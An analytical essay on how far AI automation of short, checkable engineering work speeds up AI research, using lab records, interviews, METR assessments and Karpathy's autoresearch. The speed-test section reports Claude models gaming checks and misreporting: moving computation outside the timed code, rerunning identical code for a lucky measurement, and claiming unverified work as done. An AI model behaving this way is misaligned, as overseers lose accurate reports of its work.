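At p = 0.5, raising s to 10 gives almost all of the possible gain, and even infinitely fast AI could only double the pace. At p = 0.95, the limit is a 20-fold speedup, and raising s well beyond 10 still helps. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes a similar distinction. In its model, better AI gets more research done with the same computing power, which resembles a larger s, and takes over tasks that only people could do, which raises p.

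Neither value of p was measured. The first comes from eight people's guesses about their own time in 2024. The second rests on a passing phrase in Anthropic's essay, and "single-digit" could mean anything from 1% to 9%, which would put the limit anywhere from 100 down to 11. People also have work left besides setting directions, and Anthropic warns that human review could become the bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than people can check it. If review took another 10% of the original working time, p would fall to 0.85, and speeding up that 85% tenfold would make the whole only 4.3 times as fast.

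Owen asked about specific engineering tasks, while Anthropic's figure covers everything except choosing directions, including analysis of results, which Owen's participants expected to be hard to automate. The two values therefore don't show that p rose from 0.5 to 0.95 between 2024 and 2026.

### Why hours are a poor measure of progress

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work that gets done faster. In practice, researchers with faster tools take on more projects. *The Novelty Bottleneck* mentions a counterpoint from 1988, Gustafson's law, which describes how much larger a problem one can tackle in the same time.

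A hypothetical researcher who spends one day choosing each project and 19 days carrying it out completes ten projects in 200 working days. If AI makes the 19 days of work ten times faster, each project takes 2.9 days, and the researcher can complete about 69 in the same time.

Whether progress also rises sevenfold depends on how good the extra 59 projects are. A doctoral student whom Field and colleagues interviewed described research ideas as having a "long tail", in which most are mediocre and a few matter a great deal. The researcher should make about seven times as many important findings if the extra projects are as likely as the first ten to be among those few, but the extra projects may add little if the first ten were already the best ideas available.

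Working hours can also understate the effect of automation. A researcher may have put off a promising idea for years because it would take three months to program. Records of working time would not include that idea, but faster coding might make it possible to pursue it and discover something. One of Owen's participants said more generally that the effect of automation could be much greater or much smaller than an estimate based on hours.

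### Experiments that wait for chips

The formula also leaves out machine time unless someone adds it, and Owen's participants estimated only how much of their own labour AI could save. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it takes a long time to learn whether an algorithmic change has improved a model. So faster coding may do little to speed up research if researchers are already waiting for chips to run their experiments.

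*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, explores this objection through March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. Forethought found them through its professional contacts and considers their views most typical of researchers who expect fairly quick progress.

The interviewers asked each researcher to imagine that their company had 30 AI copies of every employee, each as skilled as the original and able to think 30 times as fast. This would give the company 900 times as much mental labour. The copies would run on extra chips, and the company's computing power for experiments would keep growing at the usual rate. The researchers estimated how much faster one of their past projects would have gone, and then how quickly the company could make several years of normal progress.

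Most researchers named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for computing power, in which case faster coding would only lengthen the queue. Forethought summarises the estimates of overall progress as between 2 and 20 times the normal pace, with high uncertainty. In Amdahl's law with s = 900, a doubling implies that labour accounted for about half of the original time, and a twentyfold gain implies about 95%. These match the two values of p in the earlier example, but the remaining time here consists mainly of computers running rather than people thinking.

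The researchers said the time needed to write code usually limits small experiments, so faster coding would allow many more of them. Suppose a small experiment takes eight hours to code and one hour to run. If coding becomes ten times faster, the total falls from 9 hours to 1.8, a fivefold speedup. If a large experiment takes just as long to code but 30 days to run, the total falls from 728 hours to about 721, a speedup of only 1%. Researchers can do other things during those 30 days, but other experiments can't use the same chips.

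Eleven of the 25 researchers in Field and colleagues' study raised computing power as a possible limit, although some thought companies could overcome it by building more. The claim that most of the work is short engineering may therefore be true of researchers' hours but be weak evidence about the pace of large experiments.

### Getting more out of each experiment

The main reply to the compute objection is Aschenbrenner's, that better labour wastes fewer chips. Forethought's interviewers asked about four possible savings: experiments without bugs, better-designed experiments, smaller experiments wherever possible, and better allocation of staff and chips. The first three columns of estimates below refer to how much faster the experimental part of a project would go, the fourth to the whole project, and the last to AI progress in general. (The factors in the last column come from dividing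 the years of normal progress by the years each researcher thought it would take.)

| Researcher | No bugs | Better design | Smaller experiments | Better allocation | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3× | 1.15× | 1.05× | 1.2× | 1.5–3× |
| 2 | 1.5–2× | less than for bugs | more than for bugs | about the same as for bugs | 3.3× |
| 3 | 2–5× | 2–4× | 10× | 10–100× | 20× |
| 4 | 2–5× | 2–5× | "massively speeds things up" | little effect | 2.5–10× |
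| 5 | 1.05× | 1.1–1.15× | 1.15–1.2× | 1.05× | 3–10× |

Researcher 3 thought better allocation alone could speed up a project by 10 to 100 times, while researcher 5 expected 5%. Researcher 5's four estimated savings multiply to a factor of about 1.5 at most, yet the same researcher expected overall progress to be at least three times as fast. Faster coding and thinking might account for the difference, or the estimates may be rough.

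Most of these, like the savings Aschenbrenner expected, require research taste as well as engineering skill. Even "no bugs" is ambiguous, because one definition of a bug in the interviews included running an experiment and only then realising that the question was misguided. In Forethought's scenario, the AI copies had the same skills as the people they replaced, so its estimates don't apply directly to the uncreative systems in Clark's argument. Such systems could still remove coding errors, but the researchers said these errors waste little time in large experiments, because teams often run them at a smaller scale first.

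The savings from smaller experiments depend on whether the results hold for larger models. One researcher gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings guide a model's training. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a team testing it only on the smaller models might have dropped it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle the matter with company data. They combine computing power for research, K, and labour, L, into a single measure of research effort, F:

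F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ sets the weight of computing power relative to labour, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, extra labour can largely make up for a shortage of chips. If σ is below 1, fixed computing power caps research effort however much labour a company adds.

If labour and computing power have equal weights, and labour increases tenfold while computing power stays fixed, research effort rises 4.6 times when σ is 2.58. When σ is 0.5, it rises 1.8 times, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law with p = 0.5. As σ approaches zero, the gain from the extra labour also approaches zero.

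Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies shifted their spending towards it. This suggests chips and labour can replace each other, and gives an estimate of 2.58. But frontier models also grew, so the cost of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages. When Whitfill and Wu measured computing power by the number of such experiments it could run, the estimate fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

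The same data support both the objection and the reply, depending on whether useful experiments have to grow with the models. The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had only one report, that OpenAI spent a third as much on computing power for research as for training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run never changed. A year later, Chan, Winter and colleagues still call the evidence on computing power mixed.

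Running AI models as automated researchers also takes computing power, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists as a possible bottleneck separate from the computing power for experiments. Forethought's scenario avoided this problem by giving the AI copies their own chips, but three of Owen's participants raised it. They suggested that if automated research used too much spare computing power, laboratories might prefer to use it for experiments and larger models.

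## What OpenAI and Anthropic recorded about their own research work

In the interviews, researchers guessed how they spent their time. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began publishing figures from their internal records on which tasks staff gave to AI agents, how often the agents succeeded and how much help they needed. Both companies borrowed from Epoch AI's scheme for sorting and rating research tasks, proposed in June.

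### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

Economists who study automation often use O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American jobs and the tasks in each. The job closest to that of an AI company researcher includes the task of analysing problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which describes almost everything an AI company does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a more detailed list for AI research alone, with more than 60 tasks in six phases. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho compiled it from earlier literature and brainstorming, without observing anyone at work.

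The table gives one example from each phase. Epoch AI did not supply the examples for design and analysis, or the judgements in the last two columns.

| Phase | What it covers | Example | Short? | Checkable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Deciding whether to scale up a post-training recipe | Yes, if only the decision itself counts | No, because nobody sees how the other choice would have turned out |
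| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Planning a small test of a new learning rate schedule | Usually | Partly: a reviewer can spot flaws in the plan but can't tell if the idea is good |
| Build | Code and datasets | Writing the code for an experiment | Often | Mostly, though some bugs cause no error message |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Watching a training run and getting it back on course after a fault | Many repairs are, but the watch lasts weeks | Mostly, because the run either recovers or doesn't |
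| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Explaining why a model does badly on one benchmark | Anything from an hour to weeks | Sometimes, if a fix confirms the explanation |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Writing a memo on an experiment's main results | Yes | Only by someone who knows the results |

Building and running fit the argument best, and deciding fits it worst. The list also includes some work that does little to improve the next model, such as keeping the customer-facing service stable.

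Denain, Kwon and Ho rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far they thought current AI systems had automated it:

| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, for example by looking something up or polishing text |
| 2 | Assists: speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates: does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
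| 4 | Leads: completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Works autonomously from start to finish, with little or no human involvement |

They call these ratings "quite subjective" and hope others will find better ways to produce them. The step from 3 to 4 matters most here because at 4 a person no longer makes the decisions within a task and only approves the outcome.

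Like any log of tasks, the list can't show what share of research is short engineering work. Even the number of tasks depends on how its compilers divided the work. They split a task whenever AI might automate its parts at very different times, and they split tasks involving taste especially finely because people disagree about them. Splitting can raise the share of tasks that need taste without any change in the work itself. If 6 of 60 tasks need taste, the share is 10%, but splitting each of those 6 in two makes it 12 of 66, or 18%.

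### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of AI computing a day at the prices outside customers pay. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) points out that this ratio shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent may do in eight hours what a person does in one hour or in a week.

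OpenAI sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's categories and measured each in tokens. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of the output.

This pattern fits the argument, but the figures cover only the work that researchers delegate to agents. If a researcher spends the morning deciding which experiment to run and then asks an agent to program it, the agent's logs record only the programming. Token counts also measure the length of the output, which is a poor guide to its importance. An agent can recommend stopping a training run in one sentence, while a script to restart it may take thousands of tokens. Planning could therefore be scarce in the logs because agents do it badly, because researchers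 prefer to do it themselves or because it takes few words. OpenAI's logs could look the same whether coding filled 30% of its researchers' time or 90%.

The growth in technical help is more informative because OpenAI has evidence of it that doesn't depend on an AI system's sorting. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had run into trouble. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal support channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-staffed channel that took over the traffic. A researcher can usually tell whether the advice worked by running the experiment again, so agents do seem to be taking over short, checkable work here.

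The number of experiments per active experimenter also rose, reaching its highest level in August since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. The company's computing power had grown significantly too, so the increase can't be attributed to agents alone.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would have taken a person and to judge whether the agent had completed it. Success rates generally rose between January and July across several task lengths. OpenAI left out sessions with uncertain outcomes, which are probably more common when a task is hard to check. If so, the success rates mainly describe the more checkable part of the work that researchers delegated.

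Even on this part, agents needed human help at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. As a rough illustration, suppose the need for help arises at random and at a constant rate. A 50% chance of needing help during a six-hour task then means a chance of about 11% for each hour of equivalent human work, and a 60-hour project would need about seven interventions on average.

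Seven interventions might take a researcher very little time, but the count doesn't show what they contributed. If they only correct file paths, one person could supervise many agents, much as in the scenario Anthropic's essay describes. If each one supplies the idea that keeps the task from failing, the researcher is still doing the difficult part.

### Fifteen minutes or three hours

In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam used OpenAI's chart of success rates to estimate an 80% time horizon of about 15 minutes for real research tasks. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview is 3 hours 6 minutes, about twelve times as long. Taken at face value, the comparison suggests that most of the skill AI systems show on benchmarks does not transfer to research.

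Differences between the two measurements could exaggerate the gap. OpenAI's researchers used its own agents, whereas Claude Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model, so part of the gap may come from the models. METR's human times mostly come from skilled people who were new to the project, while OpenAI's are a classifier's estimates. If the classifier estimated times for an experienced team member, they would be much shorter than METR's for the same job. For example, if a job that takes an insider 15 minutes takes a newcomer an hour, the horizon on OpenAI's tasks would be an hour by METR's standard, and the gap would shrink to about threefold.

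Other differences could make the gap look too small. Agents get no help on METR's tasks, but OpenAI's successes include tasks in which a researcher stepped in. Without that help, OpenAI's success rates would be lower and the horizon shorter. Leaving out uncertain outcomes may also have removed many of the tasks that are hardest to check.

Researchers' requests are also often incomplete, while METR's tasks come with full instructions. Any estimate of how well benchmark skill transfers should account for this difference. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, 80,000 Hours lists the nature of the gap between clean and messy tasks among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting advanced AI.

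The two horizons are therefore too different to justify dividing benchmark results by twelve. A fair comparison would test the same model, without help, on both sets of tasks and time the same kind of person on both. Until someone does this, Naam's figure is little more than a reason to doubt that a three-hour horizon on METR's tasks means reliable three-hour work in a laboratory.

### How much of the work Claude leads

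In its R&D Automation Index, published in September, Anthropic applied Epoch AI's ratings to its own work. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work. It did not reach level 5 in any area measured. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, that would mean finding a problem, deciding what to do about it, and developing, testing and deploying a solution without human involvement.

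The Chinese technology news site IT之家 (2026) reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July. It organised them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff did these tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model then assigned the ratings.

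The index comes closer than OpenAI's token counts to describing research as a whole, because it starts from records of the company's work and not only from what agents produced. But it misses any thinking that researchers don't write down, such as thoughts about a problem on the way home. And unless Anthropic weighted the tasks by time, a ten-minute job may count as much as a month-long one.

The ratings are another weak point, since Anthropic used its own model to judge how much that model contributes. Levels 3 and 4 differ in how closely a person directed the work, but written records may show only that Claude produced an analysis. Small rating errors could noticeably change the headline figure. If the true shares were 20% at level 4 and 70% at level 3, and the rater wrongly promoted one in ten of the level-3 tasks, the index would show Claude leading 27% instead of 20%.

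Errors of that size can't easily explain the rise from under 1%, if Anthropic rated both months the same way. But the rise may make the change look more sudden than it was. If many tasks were just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have brought many of them up to level 4 at about the same time.

More than 64% of the work must be at level 3, where Claude does large pieces while a person makes the decisions and puts the pieces together. This fits a version of the argument in which the pieces are short and checkable but connecting them isn't yet automated. It is weaker support for the claim that AI systems could advance the research by themselves.

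### Counting code and judging sessions

Anthropic also reports in its June essay that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May. It says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) tries to work out what the figure implies for research. If each line is as useful and concise as one written before 2025, all the economic models he considers imply that coding agents have at least doubled a researcher's effective output at Anthropic. Kwa says the assumptions and conclusion are his own and that others at METR disagree.

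A simple economic formula, offered here as an illustration and not as Kwa's own model, shows how eight times as much code could mean much less than eight times as much research:

research output = C^a × W^(1−a)

C is the amount of code, W is all other work, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how much code matters. If code increases eightfold and other work stays the same, output is multiplied by 8^a. If a is one-third, output doubles. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's research staff estimated for themselves in March would require a to be two-thirds. If half of the new code is padding, useful code has risen only fourfold, and output is multiplied by about 1.6 when a is one-third.

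In April Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. That comes to about one fix per working day, so the project was very large but its individual tasks were probably short. People had put such work off because it takes a long time to learn enough about unfamiliar code to fix someone else's bug. However, the project improved a product's reliability, and it doesn't show that research on new models can be divided into short tasks as neatly.

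Anthropic also measures how often Claude succeeds in working sessions with staff. It sorts tasks into trivial, routine, substantial and open-ended. A Claude judge counts a session as successful if Claude clearly completed the tasks without needing corrections, a stricter standard than OpenAI's, which allows interventions. On open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months.

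Open-ended here means the problem has no clear specification and the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. In Anthropic's example, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days.

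Nobody had told Claude how to find the cause of the crashes, but it was easy to check whether they had stopped. A task can therefore have an open-ended method and an easily checked result. The 76% may be much weaker evidence about tasks whose results are also unclear, such as deciding whether a disappointing experiment disproves an idea.

The judge can also miss failures that nobody noticed at the time. If Claude had written the code that gave SmolLM3's two halves the same random seed, the session would probably have looked successful, since the code ran and the loss fell smoothly. The success rate can also change with the tasks people give Claude. Staff who learn which tasks suit it may give it more of those, which would raise the rate even if the model hadn't improved. They may also give it harder tasks as it improves, which would hide some of its progress. Anthropic acknowledges that changes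 in workload can cause short-term fluctuations.

People outside the company also seem to do most of the planning themselves. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Users made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Most of these users weren't AI researchers, so the result is better evidence of how people use coding agents than of how research is done.

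### Can Claude choose the next step?

The records show AI doing least in planning, which makes Anthropic's test of Claude's judgement especially relevant. Anthropic took sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a model scored poorly on a benchmark. It identified 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, a direction that led the session off course before it recovered.

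Anthropic took 129 moments from research sessions, showed various Claude models the work up to each one, and asked them to propose the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the proposal or the researcher's actual step was better. It rated the proposal better 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. With 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points.

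These figures come from moments that Anthropic deliberately chose because the researcher's step had room for improvement. Anthropic says the comparison is not like for like, and the figures don't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. When Anthropic ran the test on 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step had been strong, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time.

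The two results can give a rough idea of how Claude would do on an ordinary mix of decisions. If q is the share of decisions that are detours, and the 20% figure holds for Claude Mythos Preview, the judge would prefer its proposals at this rate:

0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

If one decision in ten is a detour, this comes to about 24%. It exceeds 50% only if more than 68% of the researcher's decisions are detours, which would be a very poor record.

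Anthropic ran the second test to check whether the judge was biased towards Claude's answers, and the result makes a simple bias of that kind unlikely. But in both tests the judge knew how the researcher's step had turned out, while nobody had tried the model's proposal. This hindsight may have made the models look too good in the first test, where the judge could hold a known failure against the researcher, and too bad in the second, where it could credit the researcher with a known success. The improvement from 51% to 64% is more reliable than either figure alone, because both models were tested on the same moments with the same kind of judge.

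Anthropic considers the test relevant because day-to-day research is "largely a chain of these next-step decisions". In one sense that is true of any long activity, so it supports the argument only if a system that chooses single steps well will also do well over a whole investigation.

The study didn't test that, because each model chose one step, starting from work that a researcher and Claude had already done together. In an investigation of its own, a model would have to work with the results of its earlier choices, including the bad ones. If its first assumption was wrong, it might spend a week on the wrong explanation even though each step seemed reasonable. Anthropic could test this by letting a model continue from each detour and comparing how long it and the researcher take to find the answer.

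The steps also differ in importance. Opening the wrong log file may waste five minutes, while wrongly deciding to investigate the benchmark score at all could waste a month. Every session began after somebody had chosen the problem, so the study doesn't cover that choice, which Anthropic itself considers Claude's main weakness. Day-to-day research may well be a chain of small decisions, but the value of completing them depends on which problem was chosen.

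OpenAI's intervention figures could help to further test the idea that research is a chain of similar decisions. If it is, agents should need about as much help per hour in long tasks as in short ones. A higher hourly rate in long tasks would suggest that they contain harder decisions, or that small mistakes build on one another. OpenAI reports that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex. This is compatible with either a constant or a rising hourly rate, because a longer task gives an agent more chances to need help.

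### Work that fits no list

A more basic objection is that much of research doesn't divide into tasks. The online essay *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* uses the term "dark matter" for the work in a big project that doesn't fit neatly into any category. This includes taste, coming up with ideas and other things that nobody knows how to train an AI system to do. Denain, Kwon and Ho similarly argue, in discussing benchmarks, that fine-tuning a small model differs from coordinating five projects at once in a million lines of code without a clear criterion for success.

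Suppose a researcher notices an odd dip in a graph while checking something else, remembers a colleague's failed experiment from last year and mentions it over lunch. The colleague then drops a plan that would have wasted a week. An observer could classify these steps as monitoring, analysis and communication, but an AI system that did each of those tasks well might never have connected them. If much of the progress comes from such connections, a company could automate most of the tasks on the list and gain less than one would expect from the ratings.

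According to a reply in the same essay, a laboratory can benefit from AI without automating the dark matter, by speeding up the listed tasks and leaving the rest to people. Writing code, running experiments, looking for suspicious logic and flagging runs that go wrong all take up a lot of researchers' time. These tasks also suit AI training, because developers can collect many examples with clear scores or have models imitate what their own researchers type. Getting results sooner lets researchers try more ideas and learn faster which ones work.

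This is a good answer to the view that AI can't speed up research until it can do all of it. It is weaker support for the claim that AI systems already have most of the skill that research needs, because it relies on people to supply the missing skill. By Amdahl's law, the work people still do also limits the overall speedup. The essay notes that evidence on whether an idea was good is sparse and arrives long after the idea, so faster coding shortens only part of the wait.

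A defender could also argue that the dark matter exists only because people do the work. Denain, Kwon and Ho suggest that AI systems might not need to write memos to one another, and that future systems might make progress in ways unlike human research. Thousands of agents with access to every past experiment might not need a chance conversation to connect two results. This is possible, but it makes today's task records weaker evidence, since they describe how people and agents work together now.

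Measuring the pace of progress is another way to answer the objection, because the pace reflects any work missing from the list. METR did this with access to Anthropic's internal information in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration.

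If that is right, the unlisted work hasn't prevented a substantial speed-up. But a doubling is much less than the eightfold growth in code or the fourfold gain that research staff reported. These figures cover different periods and groups of people, so they can't be compared exactly, but they fit the view that faster engineering only partly turns into faster progress, whether because of unlisted work, limited computing power or less valuable extra projects.

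Outsiders can't tell which of these matters most. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that even people who saw this evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

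## Two short optimisation loops: Anthropic's speed test and Karpathy's autoresearch

It is unclear from the companies' records how much agents add to research as a whole. Two smaller cases are easier to judge because a person chose the goal, the starting code and the scoring method before the agent began. In both, an agent edits a program that trains a small language model, runs it, checks the score and tries again. These cases probably fit the argument about short, checkable engineering work most closely.

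### Making a training program faster

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same job, which is to make a small training program run as fast as possible while it still passes a fixed set of correctness checks. The program runs on an ordinary processor (a CPU), with no GPUs, as Anthropic explains in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5. (A system card is a report on a model's abilities and safety that comes out with the model.) The score for one attempt is

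speed-up = time the original code takes / fastest time that passes every check

so a model that cuts a 100-minute training run to two minutes scores 50. Anthropic averages the score over many attempts. An expert's reference solution is four times as fast as the original, and Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to match it.

Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Clark reports a rise to 52 times in April 2026. In June 2026 Anthropic found that all its past runs had used whatever type of CPU was free, so part of each score depended on the hardware. It then retested the recent models on a single type of CPU.

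| Model | Date | Speed-up first published | Speed-up in the June 2026 re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 30.1 | 30.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 51.9 | 60.8 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | none | 69.6 |

The individual figures are rough. In June Anthropic listed the published value for Mythos Preview as 42.4, but the value in that model's system card was 51.9. The re-run for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 59% above the original result. Errors of that size can't explain a rise of more than 17-fold in about a year.

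The score depends on persistence as well as skill. In the re-run, Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a speed-up of 32.6, compared with 50.7 for the earlier Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8's transcripts show that it typically judged the result good enough after one round of further optimisation and stopped, though its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best.

Even this test, with its fixed checks and a clock, needed people to check how the model got its scores. In some attempts, Mythos Preview moved the real computation into a function that ran outside the timed part of the program, so the timed part only had to look up the answer. Anthropic found these attempts by checking transcripts and left them out of the average. In a different optimisation job, the same model ran about 160 more experiments after it had finished improving the code, most of them reruns of identical code to try to get a lucky measurement.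 It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best while noting that the stable median was about 7.58.

### From running speed to research progress

Anthropic warns against reading the multiple as a real-world training speed-up, because it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Frontier training code leaves much less. If a laboratory's code already runs its GPUs at 40% of their maximum arithmetic speed, a program that does the same arithmetic on the same chips can be at most 2.5 times as fast. An agent that achieved a 52-fold gain on frontier code would deliver in one session almost half, on a logarithmic scale, of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues traced between 2012 and 2023.

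The multiple is also a poor measure of how much human work the agent replaces. For a related test of writing fast kernels, Anthropic estimates that a person would need one hour for a 4-fold speed-up, eight hours for 200-fold and forty hours for 300-fold. Going from 200-fold to 300-fold therefore takes thirty-two more hours, compared with seven to go from 4-fold to 200-fold. For the training test, there is an estimate only for a 4-fold speed-up. A model that reaches 52-fold has clearly done more than a skilled person would in a day, but it is not thirteen times as good as that person.

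Anthropic's measures of its overall pace rose far less than the test scores. In June, when Mythos 5 scored 69.6, Anthropic judged that AI assistance was still well short of doubling its pace of progress, and that AI helped mostly with carrying out engineering work and little with research judgement. METR later estimated roughly a doubling, which is also small compared with the 17-fold rise in test scores. Anthropic had given a reason to expect a wide gap in April. Returns to research effort diminish, so it expects doubling the rate of progress to take far more than doubling each person's productivity.

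Another reason for the gap may be that the test checks the model's work automatically, giving every version of the program a time and a pass or fail. In ordinary work Claude has to decide to check, and often it doesn't. Anthropic used Claude to search 886 everyday uses of Mythos 5 for clear mistakes, and found 41 in which the model had stated an unverified guess as fact and 16 in which it had reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. In one case the model was monitoring a new software release and reported no sign of errors, but it had looked for only one kind. After the fault was discovered, the model undercounted the errors by a factor of 20. A model can therefore be superhuman at a task with a built-in check and unreliable at a similar task where it has to check its own work.

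Anthropic described such tests in 2025 as short subtasks that a junior researcher might meet daily, as opposed to the longer work of the full role. In September 2026 it skipped them for Claude Mythos 5.1 because recent models had beaten the highest human scores on many of them. It did report results from CoBench, which gives a model a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and asks it to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. The model's answer is checked against theirs. This is closer to real debugging than a speed test is, but it still covers only problems whose answers someone already knows.

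### How autoresearch works

Speeding up a program leaves the model it trains more or less as it was, so a checker can compare old and new results directly. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, which he released in March 2026, lets an agent change the model itself. Karpathy was one of OpenAI's founding employees and later led AI at Tesla. His launch post, which Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, an online article, reproduces in part, describes a simple loop:

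1. A person writes a text file that tells the agent what to do, what to leave alone and when to stop.
2. The agent reads the training code and chooses a change, such as a different learning rate, batch size or network design.
3. The changed model trains from scratch for exactly five minutes.
4. The program measures how well the model predicts text that it did not see in training.
5. If the score beats the best so far, the agent saves the change and builds on it. If not, it goes back to the previous version.
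6. The agent chooses another change.

The score needs some care, because the agent can change almost everything. The usual loss is an average per token, and a model that cuts text into longer tokens has more to predict each time. Autoresearch uses bits per byte, which removes the effect of token length:

bits per byte = loss per token / (bytes per token × ln 2)

A model with a loss of 3.0 on four-byte tokens scores about 1.08. One with a loss of 3.5 on five-byte tokens scores about 1.01, which is better even though its loss per token is higher.

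The five-minute limit makes very different designs comparable and stops the agent from winning simply by training for longer. It also favours whatever learns fastest in the first five minutes. Take two invented designs whose scores after t minutes are

A: 0.95 + 0.30 × t^(−0.3)

B: 0.85 + 0.50 × t^(−0.3)

After five minutes A is ahead, with 1.14 against B's 1.16, so the agent would keep A. B overtakes it at about ten minutes and is ahead after five hours, with 0.94 against A's 1.00. Hugging Face's test of learning rate schedules had the same problem, since the schedule that looked worse caught up only near the end of the run.

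### What 700 experiments found

Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, an article for Fortune, reports Karpathy's results. Over two days the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, though still a fairly small one, and it trained 11% faster. (Five-minute runs in strict sequence would allow only 576 experiments in 48 hours, so some runs must have been shorter or parallel, or the two days are approximate.)

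About one experiment in 35 succeeded, and on the larger model the average gain was roughly half a percent per change, since 1.005 multiplied by itself twenty times is about 1.11. Gains this small are hard to tell from luck. Suppose none of the 700 changes did anything, and scores varied only by chance. The second run, counting the unchanged model as the first, would beat it half the time. The third would beat both earlier runs a third of the time, and so on. The expected number of false improvements is

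1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/701 ≈ 6.1

The agent kept 20 changes, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole result, but it could explain a few of them. The test on the larger model is valuable partly because a lucky score on one model should not make another train faster. Repeating each winning run a few times before saving the change would also remove most of the false improvements, and each repeat would take a few minutes.

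The 11% is a combined figure, so readers can't tell from it how much any single change contributed. Kahn also doesn't give the size of the gain on the small model, so readers can't tell whether the benefit shrank on the larger one.

Tobias Lütke, who heads the e-commerce company Shopify, ran autoresearch on a model trained with company data and reported a 19% improvement after 37 experiments. This supports Karpathy's claim that agents can work this way on any measure that can be evaluated efficiently, although it is Lütke's own account of a single overnight run.

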